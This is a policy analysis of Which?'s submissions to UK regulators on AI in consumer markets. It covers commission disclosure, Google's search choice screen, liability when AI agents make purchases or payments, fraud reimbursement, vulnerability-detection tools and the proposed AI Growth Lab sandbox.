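An AI tool that recommends loans might earn commission on some of them. The law already bans misleading omissions, and Which? argued in its Mills Review response that customers may need to know how a firm makes money from an AI tool before they use it.

But it added that transparency is "only meaningful if the consumer can find credible alternatives". If every comparable tool earns commission, a customer who learns this can only accept it or go without. Which? has found that people often feel powerless to challenge organisations that hold their data, partly because they depend on those organisations' products. It called the result "rational disengagement", meaning that people stop paying attention to disclosures they can't act on. Yet they still worry. Concern about how businesses collect and use data rose from 60% in August 2023 to 71% in the most recent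 survey, according to the tracker behind Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*.

People who refuse to share data may also be put at a disadvantage. Lenders and insurers know little about people who are new to a market, and Which? warned that AI could reproduce the disadvantages these people already face and create one for established customers who value their privacy. Which? had made a related argument to the ICO about online tracking. If firms track everyone except people at risk of discrimination, they may infer that anyone who rejects tracking is vulnerable and treat that person worse.

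Which? did not give the FCA a measured case of this happening. It is still a serious problem for any policy that relies on consent, because customers are not really free to refuse if refusing raises their premiums.

### Choice in online search

In search, the CMA can do more than require disclosure. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status, a finding of substantial and entrenched market power that allows the CMA to impose binding conduct requirements. It proposed four such requirements in January 2026, and Which? (2026) supported all four as first steps. The full response is public.

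One requirement would make Google show a choice screen, where people pick their default search service from a list. Which? wanted the list to be open to AI services, because 51% of UK adults in its September 2025 survey used AI search tools. Only 24% of adults used them at least a few times a week, compared with 82% for traditional search engines. Later Ofcom research, reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, found that 64% of adults had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, but that figure covers all uses, not just search.

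Defaults also influence which AI tools people use. In the Which? survey, 27% of Gemini users and 26% of Meta AI users said they started using the tool because it was the default in an app.

Which? was concerned that the criteria for getting onto the list were too vague. For example, a service would have to appeal to a "significant proportion" of UK users, which Google could interpret in its own favour. Which? suggested tightening the wording, perhaps by explicitly mentioning AI-based search, and involving the CMA more closely when Google drew up the first list. It also backed a two-week "test-drive" of the chosen service.

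On 23 September the CMA (2026) published revised proposals that explicitly allow AI assistants onto the list if they meet the criteria. This is close to what Which? suggested, but the CMA said it had listened to publishers and search providers as well as consumer groups, and cited the growing use of ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the screen would have 12 slots and the test-drive would last at least a week.

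Google opposes including AI assistants and OpenAI supports wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, objected that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. If DuckDuckGo is right, people might get a longer list without much more real choice. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still analysing responses on 5 November and expected to decide by the end of the year.

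The CMA has already decided the other three. On 17 June it required Google to rank ordinary search results fairly and to let people transfer their search data to other services. Which? had called for both requirements to go further. It pointed out that ordinary results take up less of the page as AI summaries spread, and it wanted rival search engines to get Google's data without each user having to share it.

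The remaining requirement, imposed on 3 June, gives publishers control over the use of their content in AI summaries. Which? had supported this because publishers were losing clicks, and it expected consumers to benefit if publishers could afford better content. The CMA announced that publishers can refuse to let Google use their content in its AI features, and that Google must credit the content it does use with clear links. Google has nine months to comply. The full decision, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), also bars Google from ranking publishers lower in ordinary search results for opting out.

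Links make answers easier to check but do not guarantee that they are accurate. In the chatbot test, Copilot listed Which? as a source but did not follow its advice. Opt-outs could make summaries worse if reputable publishers leave and Google relies more on forums. AI Overviews had already used a three-year-old Reddit thread to answer a question about when to book flights. Which? expected opt-outs to have little effect on Google's AI because its index of the web is so large, but Google can still lose many of its best sources.

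The CMA had proposed to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms, including payment, for publishers. Which? objected that little evidence suggested better controls would change what Google pays, and asked the CMA to reconsider the fixed wait. In June the CMA set no payment terms, but said it would bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. It linked this to Google's May announcement that it would build more AI into search, not to objections from consumer groups.

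## Liability, redress and rights that should not be suspended

When Which? asks for accountability, it wants an identifiable firm to answer for a consumer's loss and the consumer to be able to reach that firm. This demand is more concrete than the CMA's voluntary accountability principle for foundation models.

The law already provides much of this when a business uses an AI agent to deal with its customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) says businesses are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. So if a shop's refund agent ignores the shop's extended returns policy, the shop can't send the customer to its software supplier. The guidance explains existing duties, which the CMA can enforce with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and a business may also have to compensate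 the people affected. The CMA expects firms to test agents before using them, have an experienced person regularly review the agents' work, and fix problems quickly.

The comparison with an employee works less well when the agent acts for the customer. One of the CMA's examples comes close to this situation. In it, a comparison service's agent asks people what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals, and the company has to disclose how much of the market it searched and any links it has with suppliers. But the example doesn't cover an agent that also buys the product. The customer would then be dealing with the agent's provider, the seller and a bank, and each could blame the others.

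Which? raised this problem in its published response to the Mills Review, six days before the CMA's guidance appeared. It worried that existing laws protect a human "consumer" and may not apply when an AI agent carries out the transaction. That is probably too pessimistic as a general claim. Someone who tells an agent to buy a kettle is still the buyer, and Which? pointed out that an AI agent has no legal personality, so responsibility stays with the people or companies that deploy and control it. But those people may include a consumer who sets up an agent and gives it a budget.

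### A credit card purchase through an agent

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling. For decades it has covered items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. It depends on a debtor-creditor-supplier chain, in which the customer (debtor) borrows from the card issuer (creditor) to pay the seller (supplier).

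Suppose Priya asks a shopping agent to buy a £600 washing machine on her credit card, and the retailer goes bust before delivering it. If the agent entered her card details on the retailer's website, the retailer charged her card, so the chain is intact and Priya can claim £600 from the card issuer.

Now suppose the agent's provider charged Priya's card £600 and then paid the retailer from its own account. The card issuer could argue that the card paid only the provider, which placed the order as promised, and not the retailer, which broke its contract. On that argument, she loses the £600. Which? compared this to some PayPal payments, where a company in the middle can have the same effect.

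The bank would not necessarily win. In *Office of Fair Trading v Lloyds TSB* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that section 75 still applied when a separate company processed card payments for the retailer, so an extra intermediary does not always rule out a claim. Priya's agent, however, works for her rather than for the retailer. The answer could also change if the provider bought the machine and resold it to her, because the provider would then be the supplier. Few customers will know which of these arrangements they have agreed to. Priya could ask for a chargeback, a refund process run by the card networks, but that depends on the networks' rules and is not a statutory right.

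Few consumers have been exposed to this gap so far. In June 2026 Which? told the product safety office, OPSS, that it knew of no consumer-facing AI agents in UK retail. OpenAI had launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in the US in 2025 but withdrew it shortly afterwards. Which? expected Google to bring a similar service to the UK later in 2026. With Google's service, the customer directs each purchase and the retailer remains the "merchant of record", the business that officially makes the sale, so Section 75 would probably still apply.

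Which? asked the FCA to compare new business models with existing protections, so that companies do not design those protections out. This seems about right, because the problem depends heavily on how each company takes payment. But the comparison would not settle the law. If card issuers started to refuse claims like Priya's, customers would need a court ruling or an amendment to the Act.

Longer chains also make it harder to know who is responsible for a dangerous product. Which? gave OPSS the example of an AI agent that buys a product from an online marketplace after the seller has misrepresented important safety information. It asked OPSS to check whether the proposed definitions of the businesses with safety duties would still work when an agent acts between the marketplace and the buyer.

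### A bank transfer to a fraudster

Credit card protection doesn't cover bank transfers, which have their own rules. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks to reimburse most victims whose money went to another UK account. When the scheme began, the limit was £85,000 per claim, and banks could deduct an excess of up to £100.

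A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent in failing to meet the "consumer standard of caution". Under this standard, customers should pay attention to specific warnings from their bank, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions about it, and agree to a police report. Gross negligence means a "significant degree of carelessness", which is more than an ordinary mistake, and the bank has to prove it. The exception does not apply to customers whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves.

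Suppose Dan asks an AI agent to find a good investment, and it picks a fake bond, losing him £20,000. How much he gets back depends on how the money left his account.

| What happened | What Dan could recover from the banks |
|---|---|
| Dan sent the money to a UK account on the agent's advice | £20,000, less an excess of up to £100 |
| Dan sent it, and his bank proves gross negligence | Nothing |
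| The agent sent it to a UK account with Dan's permission | Probably the same as if Dan had sent it, but how the standard of caution applies is unclear |
| The agent sent it without Dan's permission | Possibly all of it, under separate rules on unauthorised payments |
| The money went to an overseas account or the fraudster's crypto wallet | Nothing under the scheme |

The third case is the one Which? was worried about. Dan's bank might display a warning that the agent dismisses in a fraction of a second, without Dan seeing it. The bank could then argue that Dan was careless to use an agent that can do this. The fourth case raises a similar problem if Dan gave the agent his login details, because banks expect customers to keep those secret.

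Which? wanted the PSR or FCA to issue guidance so that banks do not refuse eligible customers just because they used an agent. Dan already has good arguments, since the bank has to prove its case and using a widely available tool hardly seems grossly negligent. But guidance could spare him from having to make those arguments to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can take months. It shouldn't promise that using an agent is never negligent, because someone could give an unknown program unlimited access to their savings.

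Which? also suggested that the threshold for carelessness may need reform, because AI can now imitate a bank official or a relative so convincingly that customers have little chance of noticing. The existing test is probably adequate for many of these cases, since a person who falls for an imitation that almost anyone would believe has not been very careless.

To illustrate the stakes, Which? cited 2024 figures that it attributed to UK Finance, the banking trade body. Consumers lost £144.4 million to investment scams and were reimbursed in 50% of cases, compared with 88% for APP fraud overall. Which? describes these as percentages of cases, so they do not show what share of the money victims recovered. They are also a poor guide to how well the mandatory scheme works, because it was in force for less than three months of that year. Which? acknowledged that none of these harms are specific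 to AI agents.

Which? said the rate was low because investment fraudsters often persuade people to send money abroad or to a crypto wallet, and the scheme does not cover those payments. Clearer guidance on the standard of caution would not help those victims. If agents make it easier to invest through such channels, the scheme's limits could become a bigger problem than the definition of gross negligence.

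### Should the agent's provider pay?

Which? wanted financial firms that offer AI agents to make clear that they are liable for any fraudulent transactions the agents carry out, and to make it easy for customers to raise concerns. It based this on existing duties. Financial advisers owe their clients a duty of care, the FCA's principles require firms to work with care and skill, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 puts a similar term into every contract for a service.

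But these duties do not quite amount to liability for *any* fraudulent transaction. Dan would normally have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, and even a carefully built agent could be deceived by a clever fraud. Which? describes something closer to strict liability. There is a good case for that, since the provider can improve the agent and spread the losses across all its customers, while Dan can't inspect the model. However, providers would charge more or refuse to let agents make payments at all, a trade-off Which? did not discuss.

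The proposal also would not help people who use a tool from a company that the FCA does not regulate. The Mills Review found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise formal routes to recourse will not apply. People who use these tools must first find out whether any firm is accountable for the advice.

### Using AI to spot vulnerable customers

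Firms often learn that a customer is vulnerable only if the customer tells them. Which? pointed out to the FCA that people in a mental health crisis or cognitive decline may not recognise their own vulnerability, or may be too embarrassed to mention it. Companies are developing tools to look for signs of vulnerability in speech patterns, unusual transactions and how often someone gets in touch.

Which? suggested that the FCA may eventually need to tell firms that relying only on staff observation and self-disclosure to identify vulnerable customers no longer meets the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm. If a reliable tool existed, failing to use it could count against a firm. This could also affect refunds, because a bank that overlooks a customer's vulnerability may wrongly hold them to the standard of caution.

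Which? was careful about the word "reliable" and conceded that these tools are unproven on a mass scale, that some lack a robust scientific basis, and that they may misread context or have cultural biases. Employees might also stop using their own judgement. Even a fairly accurate tool would make many mistakes. For example, if 100 of a bank's 1,000 customers are vulnerable, and a tool flags 90 of them along with 10% of the other 900, half of its 180 flags will be wrong.

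A wrong flag may only mean an unnecessary phone call, but it could also mean a blocked payment or a refused loan. Correct flags also carry a risk, because a firm that can tell who is confused or under pressure could use that knowledge to sell to them. Which? warned about this kind of exploitative personalisation elsewhere in the same response. If firms are expected to use these tools, there would need to be strict limits on what else they do with the results.

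### The FCA and the Mills Review

The Mills Review left the existing framework in place, but concluded that accountability becomes harder to trace as people hand more control to AI, especially when models change over time and firms rely on outside suppliers. It described five roles a person can have when working with AI. At one end, the person operates the AI as a tool. Further along, the AI recommends and the person decides, or the AI prepares an action for the person to approve. At the far end, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person only observes.

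That supports the concern behind both of Which?'s examples. The review's seven recommendations include enabling "the foundations for agentic finance" and adapting the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) says these are recommendations for the FCA Board to consider, so publishing them in July did not commit the regulator to all of them. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the perimeter within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.

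Responding to the review, the FCA credited the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives personally accountable. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) announced a bill that would halve the regime's overall burden and focus on the most senior people. The bill would also merge the PSR into the FCA. That could help with Which?'s request for guidance, since a single regulator would oversee both the agents that financial firms offer and the reimbursement rules.

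### The AI Growth Lab

DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, made the case for a cross-economy sandbox in which ministers would deliberately suspend rules. This differs from the worry about agents, which is that an existing protection may turn out not to apply.

DSIT argued that some rules needlessly assume a person will do the work. Its most persuasive example is radiology, where the law requires an identifiable, registered professional to take responsibility for each scan and its interpretation. AI cannot be registered, so it can't read scans alone, however accurate it becomes. A supervised trial could show whether lifting that requirement gets patients treated sooner without putting them at risk.

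The economic evidence is less convincing. DSIT wrote that the FCA's innovation programme, which includes a sandbox, had sped up firms' time to market by 40%, and that companies in the Lab could expect 6.6 times more investment than without sandboxing. Promising companies are more likely to win a place in a sandbox, and they might have raised more money anyway.

DSIT proposed "red lines", rules that no trial could ever suspend. It intended them to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. In its full response, Which? welcomed the inclusion of consumer rights and redress, and asked the government to add two more groups of rights:

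- data protection and privacy rights
- protections against discrimination

The addition matters even though fundamental rights are already on the list, because the Human Rights Act mainly binds public bodies. If a private insurer misuses a customer's data or turns her away because of her race, she relies on data protection law and the Equality Act. Unless the red lines include those laws, a minister might be able to relax parts of them while leaving human rights law untouched.

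DSIT also promised that consumers' claims under consumer law, contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) "would remain unaffected". This is valuable, but a claim can become harder to win if the rule supporting it no longer applies. A patient whose scan an AI misread could still sue for negligence, but could no longer point out that the law required a professional to check the scan.

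Which? was concerned about redress because complaint routes differ between sectors and regulators have no shared definition of a vulnerable consumer. A product that combined shopping and health data could leave customers unsure where to complain, or entitled to extra support from one company but not another. Which? wanted the Lab's designers to deal with these problems in advance. It also wanted firms to remain liable to third parties even where regulators had given the firms some assurance about enforcement.

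Which? asked for parliamentary scrutiny whenever the Lab changes or suspends a regulation, a statutory committee of sector regulators and independent experts, and public reporting, including an accessible report at the end of each trial. It also wanted a power to stop a trial early if it was causing harm, which DSIT had already proposed. Which? and DSIT differed more on which products the Lab should admit. DSIT would give priority to products that fit its industrial strategy, have potential for growth and face regulatory barriers, while Which?'s only criterion was that the innovation must benefit consumers.

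Which? also objected that a sandbox focused only on removing rules would be "a missed opportunity", because trials can reveal where protections are missing. It made the same point to the FCA about financial sandboxes. A trial could usefully test purchases like Priya's by putting orders through several shopping agents, letting some of them fail, and seeing whether card issuers accepted the section 75 claims.

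### Making changes permanent

DSIT asked whether a successful pilot would justify streamlined powers to make a change permanent. Which? answered "No" and gave no reasons.

The government argues for these powers on the grounds that a company shouldn't have to withdraw a product that works just because its trial has ended, and that its competitors should be able to use the new rules too. It proposed to make the changes through secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an existing Act and MPs can usually approve or reject but not amend.

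One good reason to side with Which? is that a pilot can easily miss a rare harm. If a product seriously harms one customer in 10,000, there is about an 82% chance that a trial with 2,000 customers will seriously harm nobody. If 10 million people then use the product, it will seriously harm about 1,000 of them. Regulators will also watch over trial customers more closely than later ones. Ministers could avoid a sudden end to a trial by extending it while Parliament considers a permanent change in the normal way. Which? had listed the power to extend trials as good practice.

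The government has not taken this advice. On 26 March 2026, Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords whether safety obligations would be among the red lines (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" and said legislation would follow. In May the government announced the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create the sandbox powers and allow successful changes to "quickly be embedded permanently into law". The announcement included promises of protection for consumers, workers and human rights but no mention of data protection or discrimination.

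DSIT had said it would publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence. When an MP asked in June about a response, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the insights would inform further policy development, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published on 8 July, still described the powers as something the government "will seek".

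In the meantime, the government has launched a more limited version. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes a sandbox that helps companies understand the existing rules, starting with legal services. The Legal Services Board explained when it joined in June that the sandbox requires no changes to the law. Applications were open until 27 September, according to *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services*, a notice from the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Because this version suspends no rules, it does not test the red lines. Regulators could still use it to look for missing protections, as Which? wanted, although the government's stated aim is to give innovators "greater confidence".
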